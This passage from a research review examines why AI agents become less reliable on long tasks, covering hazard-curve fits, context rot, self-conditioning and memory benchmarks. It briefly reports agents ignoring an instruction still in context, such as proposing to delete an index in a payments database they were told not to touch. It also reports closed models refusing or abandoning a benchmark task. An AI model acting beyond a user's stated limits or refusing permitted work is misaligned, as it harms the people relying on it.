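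METR fits a different curve, the log-logistic, which has the form S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β), where β controls how steeply success falls. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's, so the 12 seconds would become about four minutes under the log-logistic. Hamilton found that the two curves fit about equally well, with the log-logistic fitting slightly better. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible on general grounds, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

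More data would help, but much of it would have to come from very short tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, and one with a rate of 98% has a 13% chance. Failures on a 12-second task may also have more to do with ambiguous instructions or a faulty grader than with the task's length. Even the 80% horizon may be uncertain. Zhao reports that Jonas Moss moved it by about a factor of ten by allowing tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty.

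This affects how finely an orchestrator should divide its work. To have an 82% chance of getting all twenty parts of a job right, it needs parts that subagents complete correctly 99% of the time. It can't tell from the curves whether such a part would take a person four minutes or 12 seconds. A 12-second part is too small to be useful for most jobs, because writing the instructions would take longer than doing the work.

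### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Ord noted in 2025 that the hazard could seem to fall even if it never fell within any single task, because METR's curve combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The hazard is constant within each task, but it seems to fall when the tasks are combined.

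| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 12% |

The agent almost always fails the longer hard tasks, so nearly all the remaining successes come from easy ones, where the hazard was low from the beginning. The average alone therefore gives the false impression that agents become less likely to fail as they go.

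METR's data seem to contain a mixture like this. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when a model ran the same task repeatedly, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. This suggests that many tasks are reliably easy or reliably hard for a given model.

Zhao proves that a curve like Hamilton's can't distinguish between the explanations, because any Weibull curve with *k* below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one. In a simulation with constant hazards and mixed difficulty, the fitted *k* was 0.53, about as low as the values that changed Ord's mind. The same objection applies to the figure of 0.37 for people, since people vary in ability as well as in the tasks they face. The gap between 0.6 and 0.37 is therefore weak evidence that people's hazard falls during a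 long task in a way that agents' doesn't.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. In the table above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed (0.9² + 0.3²) / 2 = 45% of the time, the same as the success rate for a single run of a two-hour task. These rates match for any mixture of constant hazards. If the hazard really fell within tasks, with *k* = 0.6, two successes at one hour would be as likely as a single success at 3.2 hours. If the hazard rose, the matching length would be under two hours.

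Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, nine of ten leading models show a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none do when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on, so the result depends on how METR got the human times. The test also assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a short one that keeps going. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and its evidence for a rising hazard is weak. Its argument against inferring a falling hazard from the pooled curve is much stronger, because the small table above is enough to demonstrate it.

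### Is it worse to split a plan among fresh agents?

Some people have used the falling hazard to argue against teams of agents. If an agent is most likely to fail early, one that has survived the early part of a plan is less likely to fail in the next part than a fresh agent would be. On this view, several agents that each do part of a long plan must do worse than one agent that attempts the whole plan and retries when it fails.

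If agents have a 50% horizon of four hours and *k* = 0.6, one agent completes a 16-hour plan 20% of the time. If four agents each do four hours of the plan, each succeeds 50% of the time, and all four succeed only 6% of the time. A single agent that attempts the whole plan four times has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

But the calculation assumes that the hazard falls within a run. If the pooled curve reflects a mixture of constant hazards instead, splitting a task among fresh agents makes no difference. For the four-hour tasks in the table above, four fresh agents would succeed with probability 0.9⁴ on an easy plan and 0.3⁴ on a hard one, which averages to 33%, the same as for a single agent. Multiplying the average one-hour success rate four times gives 0.6⁴, or 13%, which is too low because the four parts of any one plan are equally hard. If the hazard rises within a run, fresh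 agents do better than a single agent.

The comparison is also unfair because only the single agent can retry. If each part can be checked and each of the four agents also gets up to four attempts, each part succeeds 94% of the time and the whole plan 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the single agent. Both arrangements use at most 64 hours of work (measured in human time). The team does better even if the hazard does fall within a run, because each failure wastes four hours instead of sixteen.

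The team's advantage depends on checks between the parts. If nobody can tell whether a part is right until the whole plan is finished, the team can't retry one part at a time. It also depends on the handoffs. If each of the three handoffs loses something essential 5% of the time and no check catches the loss, the team's 77% falls to 66%. At a loss rate of about 8% per handoff, the team of fresh agents does no better than a single agent, and at higher rates it does worse.

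### Whether reliability has a ceiling

These formulas can't predict how reliable agents will become, because *p* is an input. Suppose a model's error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25%. It might keep halving or level off at 0.05%, and the early figures would look much the same either way. If it levels off at 0.05%, the 50% length can't exceed about 1,386 steps without better checking.

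Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a ceiling from information theory. It is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the model's input resolves. In symbols this is *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *H*(*Y*), where *X* is the input, *Y* is the target output, *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before seeing the input, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is how much the input reduces it. (This *H* has nothing to do with the number of steps.)

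When the input fully determines the answer, as in arithmetic or a program with a complete specification, the ceiling is 1, but it is lower when something is missing. No agent, however capable, can reliably offer a client "the usual discount" if nothing in its context window gives the figure. Majumdar calls this kind of gap resolvable, because searching the company's files or asking the user would close it. A request for a more confident-looking logo leaves a gap that no added information can close, because people disagree about what looks confident.

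This ceiling applies to people as well as AI, so a new employee with the same information couldn't be sure of the discount either. It also differs from *p*, since a ceiling of 0.9 means that the input resolves 90% of the uncertainty, not that the model succeeds 90% of the time. For fully specified tasks, the theory allows perfect reliability but doesn't guarantee that any actual model will reach it.

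Majumdar also finds that the structure of the output affects how errors build up. When each part depends mainly on nearby parts, as in much structured code, the accumulated error has an upper bound. When distant parts depend on each other, it has a lower bound instead. Occasional checks by a perfect verifier reduce the error.

Even a permanent floor on the error rate per step wouldn't necessarily cap what agents can direct. If the rate stayed at 0.05% but checks caught 90% of the errors, the 50% length would be nearly 14,000 steps. But the checks would have to catch errors that the agent itself missed, and a copy of the same model might miss them too.

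## Experiments that lengthen the input or the chain of steps

The formulas for compounding errors take an agent's per-step reliability as given, so they can't show whether it falls during a long task. Experiments can measure this, but long tasks usually have both more text in the context window and more steps that depend on earlier ones. If an agent fails a 400-step job, the cause may be the amount of text, the number of dependent steps, or both.

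An orchestrator can give each subagent only the few pages its part requires if the problem is too much text, but if the problem is the number of steps, it has to assign shorter parts or check the work more often.

### More text, same question

In the usual test of a long context window, called "needle in a haystack", the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long document and asks a question that the sentence answers. Recent models get nearly perfect scores, but the question often repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the needle by matching words alone.

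Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports harder tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma makes text-retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly. But it published its code so others could check the results.

In the main experiment, the researchers kept each question and needle the same and changed only the amount of irrelevant text around the needle. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The researchers wrote eight needles, some worded more like the question than others, and tried each at eight document lengths and in eleven positions. In short documents, the better models found even the needles worded least like the question. Accuracy fell as the documents grew, and it fell faster for needles that were less similar to the question. The question was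 no harder in the longer documents, so the extra text must have caused the decline. The needle's position made no noticeable difference.

The researchers then added distractors, which are sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question, such as one about advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the document got longer. A long agent session naturally contains many distractors, like old versions of a file or a plan that the user has since changed.

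When they failed, Claude models tended to say they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. An orchestrator can respond when a subagent reports that it found nothing, but it may not notice a confident mistake.

The order of the sentences mattered as well as the amount of text. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when the sentences were in a logical order. Chroma has no explanation for this or for the overall decline in performance.

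A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. The models received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4's output wrongly stated that the history didn't include the dates needed to answer. Letting models reason before answering raised their scores on both versions but didn't close the gap.

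Longer input can also make agents less reliable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. In one of them, web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks, but success fell below 10% when the researchers put the same tasks inside a longer history of interactions, even though the information the agents needed was still in the context window. The agents mostly lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops.

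### The same operation hundreds of times

Chroma also asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word somewhere in it. A simple program would do this perfectly, but every model got worse as the run grew towards 10,000 words, and some began writing words that weren't in the original. This test doesn't isolate the effect of input length, because a longer input also requires a longer output.

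In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) built a larger test of this kind. A model reads a long list of records, performs a simple operation on each and writes out all the results. It might add a few numbers, sort a short list of identifiers, look up words in a dictionary or rearrange a table. Input and output together range from about 4,000 tokens for the shortest documents to 128,000 for the longest.

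For four of the models, the table shows the share of records each got exactly right at each length, and the share of the longest documents each completed without a mistake.

| Model | Records correct at 4,000 tokens | Records correct at 128,000 tokens | Longest documents with no mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91% | 55% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88% | 44% | 5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71% | 14% | 0% |
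| Falcon-H1 34B | 72% | 4% | 0% |

Across all the models that ran at every length, accuracy fell by a relative 62.8%. Compounding errors alone wouldn't cause this drop. A model that always got 91% of records right would be less likely to produce a perfect document as the number of records grew, but its share of correct records would stay at 91%.

Errors were also spread very unevenly. DeepSeek produced 41 perfect documents out of 240, which would be virtually impossible if each of the several hundred records in a document had an independent 55% chance of being right. At the greatest length, it still got 96% of the arithmetic records right, but only 26% of the table entries.

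The models often lost their place. In the sorting task, they frequently wrote a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers, which means they could still sort but were reading the wrong line or miscopying it. Numbering the records, which a developer can do easily, helped a lot. At the greatest length, accuracy was 64% lower in the sorting task and 66% lower in the lookup task when the records had no numbers. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which matches unnumbered results by position, so one skipped record can make all the later ones count as wrong.

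Willette and colleagues can't tell whether the longer input or the longer output caused the decline, because the two grew together. At the greatest length, models read about 65,000 tokens and had to write about 61,000. The prompts also told the models not to think, and the researchers turned reasoning off where they could, so the results are a poor guide to agents that reason before they act. Most agents would also write a short program to sort the identifiers instead of sorting them directly.

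Neither study shows whether context rot persists in the leading models of late 2026. Chroma tested models from mid-2025 and earlier, while Willette and colleagues left out closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's because these often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, lost about two-fifths of its accuracy well before 200,000 tokens, so larger context windows haven't removed the problem in every model. Models like GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 might do much better. To find out, someone would have to repeat Chroma's main experiment on them, with reasoning on and documents of up to a million tokens.

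### More steps, with the plan supplied

An agent may fail a long task because it has a bad plan, lacks some knowledge or carries out a good plan badly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the last cause in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving models both the plan and the knowledge.

The researchers gave the models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, a model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. For example, if "grape" is 14 and "chair" is −30, the total is 14 after "grape" and −16 after "chair". The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary, which stays in the context window.

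All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, which is a little easier than the others because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that was right 99% of the time on every turn would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

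Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one early mistake didn't make every later turn count as a failure. The models' accuracy on single turns still fell as the conversation went on.

### Planting mistakes in the history

A decline like this could come from the growing amount of text or from what the text contains. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues gave a model a made-up history of its own answers, with a chosen share of them wrong, and measured how well it did on turn 100.

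When the history contained no mistakes, the smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, and this part of the decline comes from length. It shrank in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But the more mistakes the researchers planted in the history, the less accurate the models were on turn 100, including the largest models without reasoning. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

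They suggest that this results from how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a conversation full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency lets a model learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, so developers wouldn't want to remove it entirely.

With self-conditioning, mistakes in a model's history make new mistakes more likely, and these then become part of the history too. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 1% of turns when its history is clean, and each percentage point of mistakes in its history adds half a point to that rate. The error rate then settles at 2%, since 1% plus half of 2% is 2%. If each point adds 0.9 points instead, the error rate settles at 10%. A small difference in how strongly a model imitates itself can therefore greatly change its error rate over a long session.

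But self-conditioning can't cause a model's first mistake, because there are no earlier mistakes to imitate. It therefore doesn't affect the chance of success on tasks that a single error ruins. It does matter on tasks where the agent can recover from errors, which include most of what coding agents do. For example, an agent that has broken a program three times has three bad edits in its context when it attempts the next one.

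### Why reasoning models escaped

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, didn't show the effect. Sinha and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3 with reasoning turned on, and their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons:

- Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards reaching the right answer. This may weaken the habit of continuing a text in the most likely way.
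- The software removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each new turn afresh. Its written reasoning didn't refer back to its earlier answers.

The difference matters for Anthropic's recent models, which keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the window by default. If reinforcement learning explains the escape, these models should benefit too. If the removal of old reasoning explains it, they might not, and their windows could fill with old mistakes and the reasoning that led to them.

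Other tests suggest that the window's contents matter. Removing the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, but telling the models to check their own answers didn't eliminate it.

Reasoning also allowed models to do many more steps at once. In another test, the researchers gave a model a list of words in one turn and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in every 9,700 steps, and Claude's to about one in 1,900.

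These 2025 results come from an artificial task. A model could also add the numbers in groups instead of one after another, so 2,176 words don't necessarily require 2,176 dependent steps. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. But they also report self-conditioning on more realistic tests, including one of online shopping.

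### Longer tasks in realistic settings

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) used tasks closer to ordinary office work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of scaffolding, for 23,392 runs in total. The table gives success rates with the simpler scaffolding.

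| | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |

The three strongest models lost only 11 to 14 percentage points between the shortest and the longest tasks. Qwen3 30B lost more than 40, so the average does not show how widely the models differed.

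Most of Khanal and colleagues' data don't fit their claim that reliability falls faster than compounding predicts. Their example is Qwen3 30B. If a 30–120 minute task has four times as many steps as a short one, the model should succeed 0.758⁴ = 33% of the time, but it succeeded only 22% of the time. By the same calculation, however, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on these tasks. DeepSeek V3, for example, succeeded 85% of the time against a predicted 74%. The average success rate also stopped falling between the two longest groups of tasks. This resembles the falling hazard in METR's pooled data, and a mix of easy and hard tasks could explain both.

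The type of work mattered more than its length. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for finished subtasks, and the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45–60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the agent reads files quickly, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25. This suggests that the number of steps is a better guide to difficulty than the time a person would take, although software engineering may be harder for other reasons too.

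The software also stopped any run that reached a maximum number of steps, used more than 120,000 input tokens or kept repeating the same action. Long tasks are more likely to hit these limits, so some of the decline may come from the limits rather than the models. Khanal and colleagues didn't test closed models, which they expect to be more reliable.

Khanal and colleagues also report "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress, in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and 4% on the shortest. However, they detected meltdowns by measuring how varied an agent's choice of tools was over five steps. An agent that uses five different tools for good reasons would score high, while one stuck calling the same tool would score zero. The 19% figure is therefore weak evidence of actual meltdowns.

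### Where success drops sharply

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in a more controlled way. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the fewest actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, however many actions an agent takes. With this measure, a task doesn't count as long just because an agent kept failing at it.

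The researchers made tasks longer by inserting extra steps that the agent couldn't skip or by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success rates usually fell slowly at first and then sharply. The sharp drop came after very little lengthening for web agents, and after more for agents working with operating systems and databases.

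Compounding would cause some of this decline even if agents handled each part of a joined task as well as ever. But it produces the largest losses at the beginning, so it doesn't explain why success would hold steady and then drop. Agents may be able to keep a few goals in order but mix them up when there are more, though Wang and colleagues' results don't establish the reason.

They also used a language model to sort failures into seven types, and checked its labels against one person's labels for 40 runs. One type is especially relevant to agents that direct work. In what they call catastrophic forgetting, the agent ignores an instruction that is still in its window. For example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index there. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from a memory limitation, where the instruction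 is no longer in the window.

Wang and colleagues emphasize planning and memory as the main problems on long tasks. In their data, forgetting, memory limitations and false assumptions together account for 27.5% of failures. The rest came from bad plans, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and accumulated earlier mistakes. Perfect memory would therefore have prevented at most about a quarter of the failures, unless forgetting also caused some of the bad plans.

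### An attempt to separate text from steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, set out to separate the two causes directly, using 10,664 runs by nine models. In three kinds of task, the models received a series of operations, such as updates to several account balances, and had to report the final result. Mittal presented the same operations in three ways:

- **Natural:** the model received one operation per turn and kept the full history.
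- **Compressed:** the model received one operation per turn, but the software kept only a recent part of the history and a record of the current state.
- **Padded:** the model received all the operations in a single turn.

Success declined faster in the compressed version than in the natural one, whereas it should have declined more slowly if long contexts caused the decline. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 50% in the compressed version and 36% in the natural one. If both versions started at 90% success with two steps, success at 32 steps would be about 36% with the compressed history and 61% with the full one. In the padded version, the odds fell by about 33% per doubling, which is statistically indistinguishable from the natural version, though success started lower. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes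 the decline.

The experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion. Compressing the history made it shorter, but it also removed the model's own earlier work. If a model loses a number it needs, it will do worse however short its context is. A test of length alone would have to remove only what the model doesn't need. Mittal's histories were also probably too short to show that long contexts are harmless. Thirty-two simple operations might take a few thousand tokens, while Chroma's conversation test used about 113,000.

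The result is still a useful warning. Developers often cut old messages to save money, and Mittal gives good evidence that doing this carelessly can make an agent less reliable.

In the fourth kind of task, each link in a hidden chain showed only where the next one was, so the models had to follow the chain by making their own tool calls. Seven of the nine models were perfect on chains of two links, though Mittal describes eight as at or near perfect. On chains of 16 links, none succeeded more than a third of the time. Qwen2.5-72B went from 87% on eight links to 13% on 16. If its reliability per step had stayed constant, it would have succeeded on about 75% of the 16-link chains, so something else must have gone wrong on the longer chains. One possible cause is formatting, since in 21% of all runs a model wrote at least one reply that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and this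 became more common on longer tasks.

The rates in this task all match multiples of 1/15, which suggests that each model had only 15 attempts per length. Two successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 38%. The models are also small or old by late-2026 standards, and include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

Mittal also uses an average per-step reliability of 0.61 to project success rates of 0.42 for eight-step tasks and 0.24 for hundred-step tasks. But 0.61⁸ is about 0.02, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. Mittal may have projected each model and task separately and then averaged the results. If 40% of the cases had a reliability of 1 and the rest had 0.35, for instance, the average reliability would be 0.61 and the average success rate over eight steps would be 40%. The projection would then mostly reflect the share of easy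 cases in the sample. It shouldn't guide expectations for a real agent.

These experiments give evidence for both causes. Accuracy fell in Chroma's main experiment, which added text but no steps. The largest models Sinha and colleagues tested handled 100 turns of error-free history almost perfectly, but did worse when the same amount of text contained mistakes. Nobody has yet varied text and steps independently on realistic tasks with the best current models.

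### People and agents on the same task

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few of these studies that tested people. Its three tasks require a long series of experiments to discover hidden rules. In one, the player explores a ten-by-ten grid and works out how five symbols affect the player's score and energy. In another, the player submits sequences of letters and infers the five rules that transform them. In the third, the player crossbreeds imaginary organisms that have three sets of genes and works out how they inherit traits.

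The researchers tested five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. A typical run used more than 60 tool calls and 35,000 tokens, and runs in the longest setting averaged more than 400 calls and 200,000 tokens. People scored much higher than the models.

To find out whether length was responsible, Luo and colleagues varied the number of symbols in the grid from one to five. As the number grew, the agents made more tool calls and got lower scores. But adding symbols also makes the puzzle harder, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. The scaffolding also put the agents at a disadvantage on the longest runs because it kept only the latest 200 messages. An agent that made 400 tool calls lost its early results unless it had written them in its notebook.

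The agents were also poor at deciding when to stop. When Luo and colleagues let them choose how many experiments to run, instead of fixing the number, Qwen3-235B cut its tool calls on the letter sequences from 99 to 25 and scored 6.44 points lower. DeepSeek-V3 cut its calls from 71 to 12 in the genetics task, though its score rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about four points in two of the tasks.

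An agent that gives up early can't direct a long project well, even if it could do each part. The researchers also describe agents that stuck with an early idea despite later results. People do this too, but in these tasks they evidently did it less or recovered from it more often.

### Whether the decline resembles fatigue

An agent late in a long task makes careless mistakes, loses its place and repeats things that have already failed. The clearest evidence that this comes from what is in the context, not from fatigue, is an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues wrote the answers for the previous 99 turns themselves. The models had done none of those turns, yet they did worse when the answers were wrong.

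A better human comparison might be a new employee who inherits a badly kept spreadsheet and copies its mistakes. The employee is rested and would do better with a clean spreadsheet.

DeepSeek-V3 made about 12 tool calls when it could stop at any point, but about 71 when the experiment required more. It could continue without trouble, so it probably stopped early because it misjudged how much evidence it needed.

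People tend to get better at a simple task with practice, as Sinha and colleagues point out, at least until they get bored or tired, but the models in their experiment got worse from the beginning. A person's decline on a repetitive task such as watching a radar screen more closely resembles the results of Willette and colleagues, whose models became less accurate as they repeated the same operation hundreds of times.

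Even there, the problem would be much easier for an agent to fix. An agent could split a 128,000-token list into 32 lists of 4,000 tokens and give each to a fresh session. If DeepSeek V4 Flash did as well on these as on other documents of that length, it would get about 91% of the records right instead of 55%, and the 32 sessions could run at the same time. The decline therefore doesn't cap work that can be split into independent pieces.

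Splitting a task into separate sessions is harder when each step depends on the one before. An agent that keeps a company's accounts can start a fresh session every month, but each session needs the previous month's closing balances and any unusual decisions that still apply. In Mittal's experiment, models with a shortened history received a record of the current state at every turn but still did worse than models with the full history.

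## Tests of memory kept between sessions

An agent that keeps a company's accounts for a year might need hundreds of sessions, and each one starts with only the text its scaffolding supplies. What the agent learned in March helps it in April only if it wrote the information down, can find the note, and has corrected it if the facts have changed. Several studies from 2026 test how well agents do this.

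### How a memory store works and fails

The simplest memory store is a folder of text files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes one that the company offers to developers. Each note has a file path, and people can read and edit the notes. The software keeps every earlier version, so the old text is still there after an agent overwrites a note.

Other stores are databases that search by meaning. Software turns each note into a list of numbers called an embedding, and notes about similar subjects get similar numbers. It also turns each new question into an embedding and returns the notes whose embeddings are closest to it.

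Both kinds rely on four operations:

1. **Choosing what to write.** A session can run to hundreds of pages, so the agent or its software writes down only part of it. It might shorten "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts" and lose the most important word.
2. **Storing the note.** The software has to fit the new note in with the old ones. It may reject "Dan likes burgers" because it treats this as contradicting "Dan likes pizza".
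3. **Retrieving it.** A search can miss the right note, or return notes on the same subject that don't apply.
4. **Correcting or deleting it.** If Dan comes to hate pizza, the old note has to go, or a later search may return it as if it were still true.

The examples come from Garg, Song and colleagues' *MemFail* (2026), a test designed to find out which operation failed. (The paper counts correction as part of storage.) Most tests of memory score only the final answer, and a wrong answer could come from any of the four operations. In *MemFail*, a language model acts as judge and sees everything in the store, along with the notes the system retrieved. It checks, in order, whether any trace of the needed fact is in the store, whether the important details survived, whether the system retrieved the note, and whether the answering model used it. The first check that fails identifies the cause.

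The questions also target particular weaknesses. In one text, a character called Sylas draws elaborate maps only right after finishing a negotiation, and the question is whether he would draw one after meditating. A system that stored only "draws elaborate maps" gets this wrong. Other questions require a chain of facts: coffee leads a person to call their mother, the call leads to a day trip, the trip to packing snacks, and the snacks to taking photographs. The last fact has almost nothing in common with a question about what coffee leads to, so a search by similarity can easily miss it.

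None of the four systems tested did well at everything. StructMem, which stores facts as a network of things and the relations between them, was good at causal reasoning but very poor at retrieving several compatible preferences, such as three kinds of hat that one person likes. Mem0, which stores separate facts, showed the opposite pattern. Retrieving more notes or using a stronger model helped little and sometimes made the results worse, so Garg and colleagues blame the systems' design.

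The texts in each set averaged under 300 tokens, so the failures didn't come from a lack of space. But the researchers wrote the questions to provoke failures, so the results don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use.

### When the facts change

An outdated note can be worse than no note. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports an August 2026 test in which researchers reversed facts an agent had already stored. An agent whose memory only ever added notes scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. This is probably because an agent with an old note acts on it, while an agent without one has to check or guess.

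This result is evidence only against memory without correction, but researchers seem to have neglected correction. Bronsdon cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers concentrate more on collecting and retrieving information than on managing or discarding it.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested several kinds of memory on tasks where an agent has to act. In one session, for example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer tells the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session they change the amount. Later still, the agent has to issue the refund, and the amount is recorded only in its memory. Agents without memory never succeeded at tasks that depended on earlier sessions. The table gives success rates for tasks in which the fact the agent needed had changed.

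| Kind of memory | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search by embedding | 70% | 35% | 45% |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 95% | 75% | 100% |

Agents that received the full transcript of every earlier session succeeded 95–100% of the time. Agents with both the fact store and the search did worse than agents with only the fact store, because the search returned old values that the fact store had replaced.

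The search usually found the right information. The current value was among the retrieved notes in 55 tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Mishra and Mishra call this an ignore rate of 0.45, and it was 0.53 in an earlier version with a simpler keyword search.

An agent that used the wrong amount may have had no way to tell which value was current, because the search could return the old and new values together without indicating which was which. "Ignore" is therefore a slightly misleading word for this. The agents with full transcripts also had both values, but they could tell from the order which came last. Dating every note might therefore fix much of the problem.

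Outdated values don't explain all of the failures. On some tasks that required several facts, agents with a clean full transcript failed to use all the facts they needed up to half the time. The measured rates are upper bounds, because the software didn't detect some cases where an agent used a value in a different format. They also come from GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, although a brief check with Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same overall pattern across kinds of memory.

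Developers' own claims usually rest on simpler tests. Microsoft's *Memora*, for example, reports that its memory system achieved the best results yet on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, using up to 98% fewer tokens. Both benchmarks consist of questions about past conversations. An agent whose memory system answers them all correctly could still issue the wrong refund. An orchestrator may also pass the wrong amount to ten subagents, which will all act on it.

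### Facts that depend on other facts

When a stored value changes, others that depend on it may need to change too. Suppose a research team plans to hire five people because it has 1,600 images to label. If the number of images falls to 1,200, a good memory system should update that number and also flag the number of hires, which may now be too high.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced StateMemBench, a benchmark of 234 scenarios. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, the best existing method gave the current answer 20.5% of the time, while the researchers' method scored 36.3%. Their method records which notes depend on which, so when one changes, the software can mark those that depend on it for rechecking.

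The conversations were about 3,000 to 15,000 tokens long, at most 1.5% of a million-token window. Given the whole conversation, the model still scored only 14.9%. Neither a larger window nor a better search would have solved this, because the model's context already contained the needed facts.

These scores make the problem look more common than it is, because Fan and colleagues chose scenarios in which simple strategies, such as trusting whatever the conversation mentioned last or most often, give the wrong answer. They also tested the same model on a more ordinary set of 306 questions and supplied all the relevant evidence. It failed 36, and model judges attributed 16 of these failures, about 5% of all the questions, to an outdated or incomplete view of the facts. Human annotators blamed this cause less often.

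The main results come from single runs with reasoning turned off, which matters because reasoning made a large difference in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. But reasoning didn't help in a small comparison on 50 of the ordinary questions. The model got 84% right without it and 76% with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Learning how a workplace works

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn from records of past work what a good employee learns gradually on the job, such as which form needs which approval and which button to avoid. The records show agents doing tasks on four websites, including an online shop and a business system called ServiceNow. The larger version of the test has about 500 records per question and 115 million tokens in total, or nearly 290,000 pages by Anthropic's conversion.

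The researchers wrote 451 questions about these sites. Without any records, the best model answered 14.1% correctly, though this is low partly by design, since the researchers kept only questions that leading models tended to get wrong. With the records, results depended heavily on the kind of memory:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Best existing search method | 48.5% |
| Search method by Wu and colleagues, with separate notes on events and strategies | 57.8% |
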